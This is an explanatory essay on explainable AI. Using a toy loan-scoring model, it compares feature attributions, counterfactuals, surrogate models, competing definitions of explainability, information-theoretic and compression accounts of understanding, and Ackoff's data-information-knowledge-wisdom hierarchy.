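# What makes an explanation of an AI system's output understandable

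## What is being explained when an AI system's output is explained?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops and tests ways of making AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. It goes back about half a century to expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules that specialists had written. One of them, MYCIN, helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs. It let them follow both its advice and its reasoning (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*), which was fairly easy because specialists had written the rules. Most current AI systems instead acquire their behaviour through training, and the explanation a person receives for an output, such as a refused loan, often comes from a separate method.

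A trained model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as the details on a loan application, and computes an output, such as a score. Its parameters are numbers that a computer sets during training by working through examples. Most parameters are weights, which determine how strongly one quantity counts towards another. Engineers choose the function's general form and the examples, but nobody picks the weights one by one.

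Take a bank with a very small model, which uses three facts about an applicant:

score = 2 × income (in units of $10,000) − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years in current job

The bank approves a loan if the applicant scores 6 or more. One applicant earns $40,000 (+8), has missed two payments (−6) and has spent one year in the current job (+1). The score is 3, so the bank refuses the loan.

Anyone who can follow that line of arithmetic can follow the whole model. For a model this simple, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the best explanation is the model itself. A large network has too many parameters for anyone to read through. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model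 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active in any one run. Someone reading one parameter a second would need nearly 89,000 years to read them all, and about 3,300 years to read only the active ones.

Even a reader with that much time would probably learn little. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers can know every weight and elementary operation of a network, and so have a complete description of it, without feeling that they grasp how it works. They attribute this to the difficulty of compressing the network into a short description. A player who follows three rules will never lose at tic-tac-toe, although the game can run in 255,168 ways. Nobody knows a comparably short way to judge a position in Go, and a network that plays Go well reflects the complexity of the game. Zednik (2019), in *Solving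 the Black Box Problem*, adds that weights interact, and that what a network has learned often does not correspond neatly to individual weights. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why an AI system that writes a summary picks one word rather than another.

So an explanation has to select, and it matters what it explains. Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) attributes much of the confusion in XAI to leaving the explanandum vague, and separates the model's prediction from the fact in the world that the model tries to predict. In the loan case, "why did the model give this applicant a 3?" is a different question from "would this applicant really fail to repay?" Even a perfect answer to the first doesn't settle the second, because the model may count a short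 time in a job against people who do repay. "The output" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the score of 3 or the resulting refusal, and the main kinds of explanation differ in which of the two they explain.

### Kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The contribution is measured against a baseline, such as the average applicant. Suppose that applicant earns $50,000, has missed one payment and has been in the job for three years, for a score of 10 − 3 + 3 = 10. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, Lundberg and Lee calculate each input's contribution by multiplying its weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

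| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($10,000s) | 4 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Years in job | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The contributions add up to −7, which is the distance from the average score of 10 down to 3.

That rule is a special case of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general method, which uses a technique from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. SHAP starts with the average applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, and averages the change in score from each input over every possible order of switching. In the loan model, the order makes no difference. It would matter if the bank doubled the penalty for missed payments for anyone with less than two years in the job. The applicant would then score 8 − 12 + 1 = −3. Switching the missed payments first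 would lower the score by 3 points, because the average applicant's three years in the job keep the penalty from doubling. Switching them after the years in the job would lower it by 6. SHAP would average the two and give missed payments a contribution of −4.5.

The contributions depend greatly on the choice of comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such methods that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, including the reference case. If we use the original model but compare the applicant with someone who only just got a loan, on $40,000 with one missed payment and one year in the job, the contributions become 0, −3 and 0. Both sets of numbers are correct, but an applicant who saw only this one would conclude that income had nothing to do with the decision.

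A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the input would have had to differ to change the output. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant's score would have been 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 and the bank would have approved the loan. An income of $55,000 or four years in the job would also have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They regard the smallest change as ideal, but add that several different counterfactuals may help more than the closest one, partly because some facts are easier to change than others. In the loan case, the applicant cannot undo a missed payment but might be able to stay in the job for three more years.

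The attribution and the counterfactual also explain different gaps. The attribution accounts for the 7 points between this applicant and the average, while the counterfactual accounts for the 3 points between this applicant and a loan. An average income of $50,000 would bring the score only to 5, still 1 point short of a loan, so the −2 for income does not mean that an average income would have been enough.

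A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that imitates a complex one and replaces it in the explanation. For the bank, it might be a single rule: refuse anyone with two or more missed payments. This rule matches the model's decision on our applicant, but it refuses a person with $80,000, two missed payments and one year in the job, whom the model approves with a score of 11. Whether such errors spoil the understanding a surrogate gives is disputed. The well-known method LIME builds a surrogate only for inputs close to the one being explained. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes how LIME makes slightly altered copies of the input, runs the complex model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights then serve as feature attributions, so the two families of explanation overlap.

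The bank could also show a *similar past case*: an earlier applicant with an income of $45,000, two missed payments and one year in the job scored 4, and the bank refused that loan too. This explanation uses no weights, so the reader has to work out which of the shared facts counted. Or the bank could send *a sentence in plain language*, such as "Your two missed payments lowered your score the most, and your income and short time in your job lowered it further." This sentence restates the attribution from the table without the numbers or the average applicant. A plain-language explanation can also be produced without an attribution. The software toolkit in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) includes a method that learns from explanations people wrote alongside past decisions, and then gives a decision and an explanation together.

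### One output or the whole model

Researchers call an explanation local if it explains a single output and global if it explains a model's behaviour in general. The table of contributions and the counterfactual are local, while the scoring formula and the rule about two missed payments are global.

A local explanation reveals more about some models than others. In the loan model, dividing each contribution by the input's difference from its average recovers the weights 2, −3 and 1. With the doubled penalty, the same calculation gives missed payments a weight of −4.5, but the model uses −3 for some people and −6 for the rest.

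Recipients tend to generalise beyond the case an explanation covers. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whom a bank refuses, advising her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also work and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. Both assumptions may be true if the bank's model is simple, but in a complicated model either can fail while the counterfactual stays formally correct. She cannot tell from the explanation which sort of model the bank has.

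One proposed remedy is to require the provider to state an explanation's limits. In an example built on German credit data, an applicant who was refused credit learns that savings of 100 marks would bring approval, that any larger sum would too if she does not open a checking account, and that changing jobs might undo the result. This still explains one refusal, but it also gives her some information about how the model treats similar cases.

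### Four words that authors use differently

*Understandability* is how well an explanation enables a particular person to understand, given their knowledge and purpose. The scoring formula is clear to a bank analyst but may be useless to an applicant who has never seen a weighted sum. *Transparency* is a property of the model. People can understand a transparent model, such as the loan model, directly. An opaque model needs a "post-hoc" explanation, which a separate method produces after training.

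*Fidelity*, or faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation represents what the system does. The full formula has perfect fidelity, and the rule about two missed payments has less. Fidelity is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems. If the bank blamed the refusal on the applicant's other debts, many people would believe that explanation, but the model has no input for debts.

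*Interpretability* is the least settled of the four terms. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define it as a passive trait, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and reserve "explainability" for the active steps a model takes to clarify itself. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) treats interpretability as a quality that explanations have to varying degrees, and explainability as requiring both interpretability and fidelity. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) uses "explainability" for methods that rank input features and "interpretability" for knowledge of a model's internals. Arya and colleagues use the two words more or less interchangeably.

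A claim that a method "improves interpretability" may therefore concern the model, the explanation or the reader, and one has to check which, because success on one does not carry over to the others. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), which collects many of these conflicting definitions, notes that an explanation can be clear, brief and faithful and still not improve people's understanding of the system.

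### Different people, different questions

Zednik uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a particular person when that person does not know the elements of it that matter for their purposes. Liao and Varshney approach the same point through the questions people ask. Liao and her collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 AI applications and listed more than 50 user questions, including "why?", "why not something else?", "what if?" and "how could I get a different result?" Feature attributions suit "why?", and counterfactuals suit "how could I get a different result?"

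The refused applicant wants at least three things, which Wachter and colleagues set out as aims for any explanation: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it and to learn what to change. The counterfactual about missed payments is poor advice on what to change, for the reason already given, but it can help the applicant contest the decision. If the bank recorded one of the two payments as missed by mistake, the refusal is unjustified.

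A loan officer looking at the same refusal has to decide whether to stand behind it. The officer needs to know what a 3 means and that it is well below the required 6. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer similar applicants and what happened to them, so the officer can check whether the recommendation fits the bank's practice. However, a person's job title is only a rough guide to what they need explained. Liao and Varshney observe that a doctor with a new risk-assessment system wants an overview of it at first and the reasoning about a particular patient later. A loan officer in the first week of using the model would similarly want an overview.

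The developer of the model may be interested in this applicant only as an example of how the weights affect decisions. Suppose two people have each been in their jobs for one year. With these weights, the one who earns $20,000 and has never missed a payment scores 5, and the bank refuses the loan. The one who earns $100,000 and has missed five payments scores 6 and gets the loan. The developer has to consider whether the bank wants a model that does this, and needs the formula or a wide range of cases to see that it happens.

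## How does information become understanding?

An applicant, a loan officer and a developer may each need a different explanation of the same loan refusal, so a definition of explainability has to account for who is asking and what they want to know. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of 105 studies, found an explicit or implicit definition in only 56 of them.

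In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 papers, discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists, and proposed a definition that leaves the aspect, addressee and context to be specified. They call a system explainable if an explainer gives an addressee information that enables them to understand a certain aspect of the system in a certain context.

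| Blank | What goes in it | Loan case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The thing that has the aspect | The bank's loan model |
| Aspect | The explanandum | Why the model refused this applicant |
| Explainer | Whoever or whatever gives the information | The software that writes the bank's letters |
| Information | The explanation | "With one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan" |
| Addressee | The person who is to understand | The applicant |
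| Context | The situation, including time pressure and what is at stake | She reads the letter at home and has two weeks to complain |

Changing one row of the table can change whether the explanation works. If the aspect is the model's weights and the addressee is a developer, the sentence in the table doesn't explain them, because it is consistent with countless sets of weights. So anyone who calls a system explainable needs to say which aspect is explainable and to whom.

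The definition also requires the letter to put the applicant in a position to understand, so sending it is not enough. Chazette and colleagues see a practical benefit in this requirement, because questionnaires and usability tests can measure understanding. But they don't specify what counts as understanding. One bank might check whether applicants can repeat the letter and another whether they can use it, and the two could reach opposite conclusions about the same letter. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* avoids this problem by defining self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour while the system runs, which a program could do even if nobody ever read them.

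*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) refines the definition for systems that explain themselves. It distinguishes the system that explains from the system being explained, and calls a system self-explainable only if the two are identical. In the paper's example, Bob gives up on a coffee machine that won't take his order. Later, in another place, an app tells him that the machine was still running its cleaning cycle. The app is explaining a system other than itself. Similarly, if a separate program such as SHAP calculates the contributions for the bank's letter, the loan model is explainable but not self-explainable.

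They also add a goal, such as trust, and define an explanation as "provably correct" information that "measurably" helps a typical member of the target group to understand. By "provably correct" they mean that the information can be deduced from proven models of the system and its surroundings, although they concede that models of the surroundings always idealise. They admit that neither condition is necessary for an explanation, but they include both because they regard explanations based on false information as undesirable.

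The stricter definition seems to have serious drawbacks. Under it, a letter that confuses every applicant wouldn't count as even a bad explanation, and a bank couldn't know whether it had explained anything until it had measured the letter's effect. Correctness is also much harder to prove for a large network than for the loan model, where simple arithmetic is enough. The support for the definition comes from two imagined traffic scenes, one of them about an ambulance driver who needs a safe way through a junction. The scenes make it plausible that people want correct explanations, which is a reason to prefer them but doesn't settle what "explanation" should mean.

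### From information to a satisfied need

People usually want to understand an output for some further purpose. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, asked how to tell whether an explanation had given a user a practical understanding of a system. A later article on the same measures, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), describes the chain of effects behind them. Instruction gives the user an initial mental model, or picture of how the system works. Experience with the system, including its explanations, refines that model. A better model should lead to better performance, and to trust and reliance that suit the system's quality. The article calls the chain deficient as a psychological account and uses it mainly to show where to measure.

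Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, extend the chain from performance and trust to any need that someone has regarding a system:

explanation method → explanatory information → understanding → satisfied need

Context affects the last two steps. Suppose the bank uses SHAP, and the applicant wants to know whether she can contest the refusal. SHAP produces the contributions −2, −3 and −2. If she doesn't know that these numbers compare her with the average applicant, the step from information to understanding fails. If she does know, and sees that one missed payment is a clerical error, the next step can still fail because the deadline for complaints has passed. Measuring only her satisfaction would give the same result in both cases, but the bank would have to rewrite the letter in the first case and change its deadline in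 the second.

Langer and colleagues claim that explanations satisfy needs in general through understanding, and that it is a mistake to list understanding as one benefit among many. There was little evidence for these links when they wrote. They found more than 100 publications that presented XAI as indispensable for meeting such needs, but most offered no data.

The claim also looks too strong for some of the needs on their own list, such as acceptance, which they assign to the organisations that deploy systems and to regulators. Chazette and colleagues note that explanations can make people more likely to adopt a system's recommendations, and can lead users to agree with wrong ones. A bank might therefore reduce complaints with a letter that sounds reasonable but leaves customers understanding no more than before. It is much harder to meet a need without understanding when the need is to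 find something out, such as whether there are grounds for a complaint.

### What the recipient has to do

The chain contains an arrow from information to understanding but doesn't describe what happens along it. Sokol and Flach, in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, put the recipient's thinking there, in a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given", as in probability theory, but the formula is a symbolic summary and doesn't produce a number. Transparency stands for the insights into the model that someone has made available. Background knowledge is what the recipient already knows about models and the subject. The recipient reaches understanding by using that knowledge to reason about the insights.

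Readers need background knowledge to interpret the loan model's weights. If the bank measured income in single dollars, the weight for income would be 0.0002 instead of 2, but every decision would stay the same. A reader who can see the whole formula but doesn't know that a weight depends on its unit would conclude that income hardly counts. Sokol and Flach report a similar error with decision trees, which are diagrams of successive yes-or-no questions. People without technical training tend to think the top question concerns the most important fact.

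Trees also illustrate the other part of the formula, reasoning, which Sokol and Flach allow either the reader or an algorithm to do. A reader can follow a small tree from the top to the decision. A very large tree is just as open to inspection, but many readers can no longer reason about it, so an algorithm has to do some of the reasoning for them. For example, it can search the tree for a similar case with a different outcome and report only the difference.

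This is hard to reconcile with another of their claims, that explanations should produce understanding and not just knowledge. They compare someone who has memorised a textbook, and so can pass the exam, with someone who can solve related problems that the book doesn't cover. The more of the reasoning an algorithm does, the more the recipient resembles the person who memorised the textbook. An applicant who learns only that four years in the job would have been enough knows the correct result of the algorithm's search, but to see whether three years would do with a slightly higher income, she would have to reason about the score herself.

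### Can an explanation exist without understanding?

The accounts so far treat information that helps nobody understand as a failed explanation at best. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, disagree. They take four established accounts of scientific explanation and argue that each applies to neural networks, however large. The simplest, the deductive account, explains an event by deriving it from a law and some facts. In the loan example, the law is the scoring formula with its threshold of 6, the facts are the applicant's details, and the refusal follows. Their own example is an 18-layer network that classifies breast tissue in X-ray images. A deductive explanation of one classification would list every weight, the structure of the network and the input values, and derive the result. Hardly anyone could follow it, but a valid deduction stays valid when premises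 are added, so they conclude that complexity never makes an output less explainable.

Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand. Erasmus and colleagues hold that understanding requires both an explanation and something from the person, such as grasping it, which gets harder as the explanation grows. They define interpretation as taking an explanation that is hard to understand and producing another that is easier.

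There are several ways to do this. One is to explain fewer cases. Take the version of the loan model that doubles the penalty for missed payments for anyone with less than two years in the job. Its full explanation needs two formulas and a rule for choosing between them. To explain only the people with less than two years, we can drop the rule and keep one formula:

score = 2 × income − 6 × missed payments + 1 × years in current job

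Limiting an explanation to certain people leaves the others unexplained but doesn't make it inaccurate. Interpretation can also approximate the original model, as the rule "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments" does, or replace terms. If the bank's system reported that "variable 2" had lowered the score, someone could replace "variable 2" with "missed payments" throughout.

The new explanation has to stay connected to the old one, or the reader will come to understand something else. Erasmus and colleagues treat similarity between the two as a good place to start looking for understanding, but they don't claim that it guarantees understanding.

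*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) recommends that researchers stop searching blindly for explanatory devices and first study the mental state they want to produce. Some philosophers would add that a list of weights no one can follow is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that we can explain things we don't yet understand, and that doing so is part of learning.

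The two sides disagree largely about the word "explanation", since both would say that an applicant with a printout of all the model's weights doesn't understand why she was refused. But the choice of definition affects what a promise to explain requires. On the view of Erasmus and colleagues, a bank that gave her the printout would have kept its promise, and she could complain only that the explanation was not understandable. On the definition of Chazette and colleagues, the bank would have explained nothing to her.

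### Which sense of information?

"Information" is also used in different senses. In Chazette and colleagues' definition, it is content that somebody gives and somebody else takes in. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) defines explainability as "the potential of information to be used for explaining", which separates information that could explain from the act of explaining. The scoring formula in the bank's files has this potential even if no one sends it to an applicant.

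In information theory, the word refers to a reduction of uncertainty, whatever the message means. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, use it in this sense to measure how much an explanation gives a particular user. Their measure is the conditional mutual information I(e; ŷ | u), where e is the explanation, ŷ the model's prediction and u a summary of what the user already makes of the case. When there is a fixed set of possible predictions, we can write it as a difference:

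I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty. If a reader assigns probability p to one of two possible outcomes, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Suppose the bank approves half of all applicants, and a reader who knows only this has to guess each decision. The reader is right 50% of the time, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. The bank now labels each case "few missed payments" or "many missed payments". Of every 100 cases, 50 get each label. The bank approves 45 of the 50 with few missed payments and 5 of the 50 with many. A reader who guesses by the label is right 90% of the time, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the reader has gained about 0.53 bits of information from the label.

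A loan officer who could already see the missed payments was right 90% of the time before she saw the label. She stays at 90% on every case after seeing it, so she gains 0 bits. The strength of this measure is that it reflects how much the value of the same explanation can vary from person to person.

However, accuracy alone doesn't determine the officer's uncertainty. Suppose a further note shows her which half of the cases are certain and which half she can predict with only 80% confidence. Her guesses don't change and she is still right 90% of the time, but her uncertainty falls from 0.47 to 0.36 bits because she now knows which guesses might be wrong.

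Jung and Nardelli define the best explanation as the one with the highest value among those the designer allows. In their worked case, the model is a weighted sum, and an explanation reveals a few of its inputs. Suppose the bank may reveal only one fact about each applicant, and the three facts vary independently, with typical spreads of $10,000 in income, one missed payment and four years in the job. Multiplied by their weights, these spreads move the score by 2, 3 and 4 points. Years in the job is therefore the best fact to reveal to a user who knows none of the three, although it has the smallest weight. If the user already knows the years, the best fact to reveal is the number of missed payments.

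The measure has serious gaps as an account of understanding. Our applicant already knows that the bank refused her, so she has no uncertainty about the refusal, and every explanation of it provides 0 bits of information. One could instead measure her uncertainty about the exact score, but a letter that stated only "3" would remove all of that uncertainty and explain very little. The measure is better suited to someone who has to predict decisions than to someone who wants to know the reason for one.

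Measuring an explanation in bits also assumes a reader who can extract everything a message contains. A reference number that ended in 7 for every approval and in 8 for every refusal would carry the full 1 bit, even if no applicant knew the code. Jung and Nardelli deal with this by allowing only comprehensible explanations, for instance by capping the number of inputs, so somebody has to judge what is comprehensible before the calculation starts. Their numerical experiment doesn't help with that judgment, because it represents the user by the average brightness of the pixels around a point in an aerial photograph of Helsinki.

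A message can carry information without being true. If the bank gave "other debts" as the reason in exactly the cases that now get the label "many missed payments", the false sentence would carry the same 0.53 bits. It would help readers predict refusals but mislead them about the reason. Leue and colleagues would exclude that sentence because it is incorrect. Under the definition of Chazette and colleagues, whether to exclude it depends on the theory of understanding one adds to the definition.

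*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) applies a related idea to training. It aims for a model whose output a user can predict with little uncertainty from a certain signal, such as whether a post contains keywords that suggest hate speech. But a model that flagged exactly the posts that contain such keywords would leave the user no uncertainty, even where the user was wrong to judge by keywords.

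### Explanations as compression

One way to address these gaps is to require that an explanation capture a pattern as well as reduce uncertainty about single outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, develop this idea for research into the steps inside neural networks that produce their outputs. They adopt the view that we understand a set of observations if we have an explanation that compresses them, so that we could reproduce them from something shorter or predict new ones.

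We could list the loan model's decisions for every combination of income from $0 to $200,000 in steps of $10,000, missed payments from 0 to 9, and whole years in the job from 0 to 19. The list would have 21 × 10 × 20 = 4,200 entries. The scoring formula and the threshold fit on one line and reproduce all of these decisions. They also give the decision for someone with 25 years in the job, who isn't on the list. A random list couldn't be shortened this way, so on this view there would be nothing in it to understand.

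Compression alone can't account for understanding, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out. A zip file is shorter than the original, but it doesn't obviously help anyone understand more. A zipped version of the list would reproduce the 4,200 decisions but give no answer for the person with 25 years, and no one could read it without unpacking it into the same long list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that explanations are the compressions that facilitate understanding. This is reasonable as a description, but it uses understanding to pick out the right compressions, so it can't fully define understanding. How useful a short form is also depends on the reader's background knowledge, which Sokol and Flach include in their formula.

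The account does show a difference that we would miss if we only tested predictions. Suppose the bank's computer never calculated a score and simply looked up each applicant in the list of 4,200 entries. The formula would still match every decision on the list, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match those inside the model. The formula would fail that test because the computer never adds anything up.

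Compression helps less when a person has received a single refusal, because one decision contains no pattern to shorten. It helps her only if the refusal letter connects her case to a pattern that covers others. Some networks may also have no short description that people can follow, as Lillicrap and Kording suspect of networks that play Go. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture instead that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that their field cannot succeed unless it is true.

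### Does the recipient build the understanding?

Several of the same authors object to the idea that people understand information as soon as they receive it. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) describes interpretation as people using their cognitive abilities to form meaning from information. *Measures for explainable AI* goes further and treats explanation as an interaction, not a property of statements.

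Our applicant calls the bank and asks which two payments the model counted. The loan officer names March and July. The applicant remembers that she paid in March, during a week when the bank itself had trouble with transfers. She connects the March payment to the transfer trouble by combining the officer's answer with her own memory. Neither the letter nor the answer contained that connection, and the bank could hardly have foreseen her question.

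The modest form of the objection, that recipients have to do part of the work, is well supported. *Measures for explainable AI* draws on psychological research into "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect a simplified and misleading understanding from correction. Two people can therefore read the same correct explanation, and it may change only one person's mind. The article also notes that explaining something to oneself helps one learn, so understanding can grow without new information.

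The stronger claim, that there is no explanation without an exchange, is less convincing. People learn why a bank turned them down by reading its letter, even if they never reply. *Measures for explainable AI* itself includes a checklist that researchers can use to judge an explanation apart from any particular user's situation, which would make little sense if statements had no explanatory qualities of their own.

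Most of the accounts can accommodate the modest form. In Langer and colleagues' chain, people "engage with" the information, and Sokol and Flach make reasoning central. The modest form is even less of a problem for Erasmus and colleagues, because they never held that an explanation contains understanding. For them, the applicant's phone call would be a request for an interpretation, and a long conversation would be a series of such requests. The compression account also fits if the reader may do the compressing, as a developer does when working out the weights from a set of decisions.

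Definitions differ on whether information must guarantee understanding. An earlier definition, which Leue and colleagues quote from Köhl and others, requires that processing the information "makes" any representative of the target group understand. If even one member resisted understanding, the requirement wouldn't be met. Chazette and colleagues use "enables", and Leue and colleagues prefer "contributes to", both of which allow for a reader who doesn't make the effort to understand.

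Dialogue is harder to fit into the definition of Chazette and colleagues, in which information flows from the explainer to the addressee. We can treat everything the officer said on the phone as the body of information, but then its content depends on what the applicant asked, so nobody can assess it in advance as they could a letter. Leue and colleagues explicitly allow for dialogue by describing explaining as a social process in which information goes back and forth until it meets the need, with each explanation as one contribution.

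Jung and Nardelli's measure can handle a series of messages, since their gains add up if we measure each one given everything before it. But it doesn't count what people learn by thinking about information they already have. Suppose the bank gives the applicant the formula and her own details. These determine the decision, so her remaining uncertainty is 0 bits before she has done any arithmetic. If she then works out that three more years in her job would have got her the loan, the measure records no gain.

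## What does the data-information-knowledge-wisdom hierarchy say about explanation, and does it hold?

Langer and colleagues' chain goes from explanatory information to understanding in one step. The data-information-knowledge-wisdom (DIKW) hierarchy, an older model from management and information science, has more steps. People usually draw it as a pyramid, with data at the bottom, then information, knowledge and wisdom. *The wisdom hierarchy* (Rowley, 2007) calls it one of the fundamental models of its field, and one that authors take for granted. If the model were right, a bank could start with the data in its records and work upwards until the applicant understood why it had refused her.

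In a chorus of *The Rock* (1934), T. S. Eliot asked what had become of the wisdom that people lose in knowledge, and then, "Where is the knowledge we have lost in information?" *The Knowledge Pyramid* (Frické, 2019) traces the hierarchy to those lines and, separately, to Harlan Cleveland, Mortimer Adler, Milan Zeleny and Russell Ackoff, who all wrote about it in the 1980s. Ackoff, a management consultant and former Wharton School professor, was the first to put all the terms into one formula, according to Bernstein's *The Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy and its Antithesis*. He did so in a 1988 lecture and then in the 1989 article *From Data to Wisdom*.

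### Ackoff's five levels

Ackoff defined data as symbols that represent the properties of objects and events. They come from observation, often through instruments such as an unmanned weather station that records the highest and lowest temperature each day. Data become information when someone processes them to answer a question that begins with a word such as "who", "what", "when" or "how many". For example, if someone asks for the average temperature in July, a computer can calculate it from the station's daily values. Ackoff called the difference functional, not structural, so the same number can be data while it sits in a file and information once it answers somebody's question.

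In Ackoff's hierarchy, knowledge is know-how. It lets people turn information into instructions and so control a system, by which Ackoff meant making the system work efficiently. He placed understanding above knowledge and wisdom above understanding. Wisdom involves judging what is worth doing. Bernstein describes Ackoff's idea of wisdom as the ability to see the long-term consequences of an act and compare them with an ideal of total control, in which people could satisfy any desire. Ackoff thought that this judgement depends on who makes it, and that people would never be able to hand it over to machines.

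Ackoff also wrote that each level includes the ones below it, and estimated that the average human mind consists of about 40% data, 30% information, 20% knowledge, 10% understanding and almost no wisdom. Frické remarks that these figures seem to have no basis. They make it easy to picture a pyramid, but Ackoff described the hierarchy only in prose. The drawing came later, as Eduardo (2026) points out in *From Data to Wisdom*, an article that shares Ackoff's title.

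The pyramid usually has four levels because most later authors left out understanding, the level that matters most for a theory of explanation.

### What did Ackoff mean by understanding?

In popular summaries, Ackoff's "understanding" answers "why" questions. The Cynefin Co's blog post *Good judgement comes from experience. Experience comes from bad judgement* (2007) calls it "the appreciation of why". Bernstein reads the 1989 article differently. Ackoff wrote more as a manager than as a scholar, so on this reading understanding means being able to assess and correct errors. On the popular reading, an explanation should enable the applicant to say why the bank refused her, whereas on Bernstein's it should enable her to find the mistake in the bank's records.

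Ackoff's undated "Toward Systems That Understand", reproduced in *Decision Record Management as a Core Executive Function* (2012), also supports both. He writes that descriptions contain information, instructions contain knowledge, and explanations, which answer "why" questions, contain understanding. But the system he then designs to produce understanding is one for catching errors.

In Ackoff's procedure, when managers make a decision, someone records it, along with the effects they expect, their assumptions, the information they used and how they decided. Later, someone compares this record with what happened. If the two match, nobody has to do anything. If they don't, someone has to explain the difference before the managers can prescribe a correction. Ackoff allowed four kinds of explanation, alone or in combination: the information was wrong, the managers decided incorrectly, somebody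 carried out the decision incorrectly, or the environment changed unexpectedly.

The same document contains a record from Kodak, where managers decided in 1987 to remove the time clocks from one part of the company. They expected to save $75,000 in the second half of that year on rental, maintenance and telephone lines. Suppose they had saved only $50,000. Perhaps someone had given them the wrong rental costs, or they had counted one saving twice. Some of the clocks might still have been on the wall, or the rental firm might have introduced a fee for ending contracts early. Each explanation would call for a different correction.

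In this text, an explanation answers a "why" question about a deviation, and the correction comes next. Bernstein's reading combines these two steps, while the popular reading omits the purpose of the answer. The text shows that Ackoff saw no conflict between the two ideas, but it can't prove what he meant in the 1989 article, which is a separate work.

Our applicant expected a loan and didn't get one, which is a deviation in Ackoff's sense. If the bank mistakenly recorded her March payment as missed, the explanation is that the information was wrong, and the bank can correct it by fixing the record. But the bank has more difficulty noticing the error, because it can check its expectations against events only for people who receive loans. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, no later event contradicts its decision, so it has nothing to explain unless the applicant complains.

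Ackoff also distinguished explanations that name a cause (a tent collapsed because of a high wind) from those that name a purpose (Johnnie went to the store to buy ice cream). Explanations by purpose make sense only where someone had a choice. Feature attributions and counterfactuals relate the model's output to its inputs, so they leave purposes out. If the applicant asks why the bank requires a score of 6, or why it considers years in the job at all, she is probably asking about a purpose. Calculations on the model can't supply it, so she has to ask the people who made those choices.

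### The refused loan on Ackoff's levels

We can place the applicant's case on all five levels.

| Level | Question | Loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | None yet | The entries 40,000, 2 and 1 in the bank's log |
| Information | What? When? How many? | The bank counted two missed payments, in March and July. The applicant scored 3 and needed 6. |
| Knowledge | How can I get the loan? | Have the March payment corrected, or stay in the job for three more years |
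| Understanding | Why did the bank refuse me? | The two missed payments cost 6 points. One is the bank's mistake, and without it the score would have been 6. |
| Wisdom | Should I contest the refusal? | A judgement about what the loan is worth to her and how much trouble a complaint would be |

Ackoff would place an explanation in the fourth row, understanding, but XAI researchers use the word for things in several rows. The counterfactual "with one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan" is close to an instruction, so it fits best under knowledge. The contributions −2, −3 and −2 are information because they show how much each input lowered the score. They explain why the bank refused the loan only to a reader who can relate them to the average applicant and to the required score of 6. A similar past case is information about someone else. So Ackoff's statement that explanations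 contain understanding doesn't apply to everything XAI researchers call an explanation.

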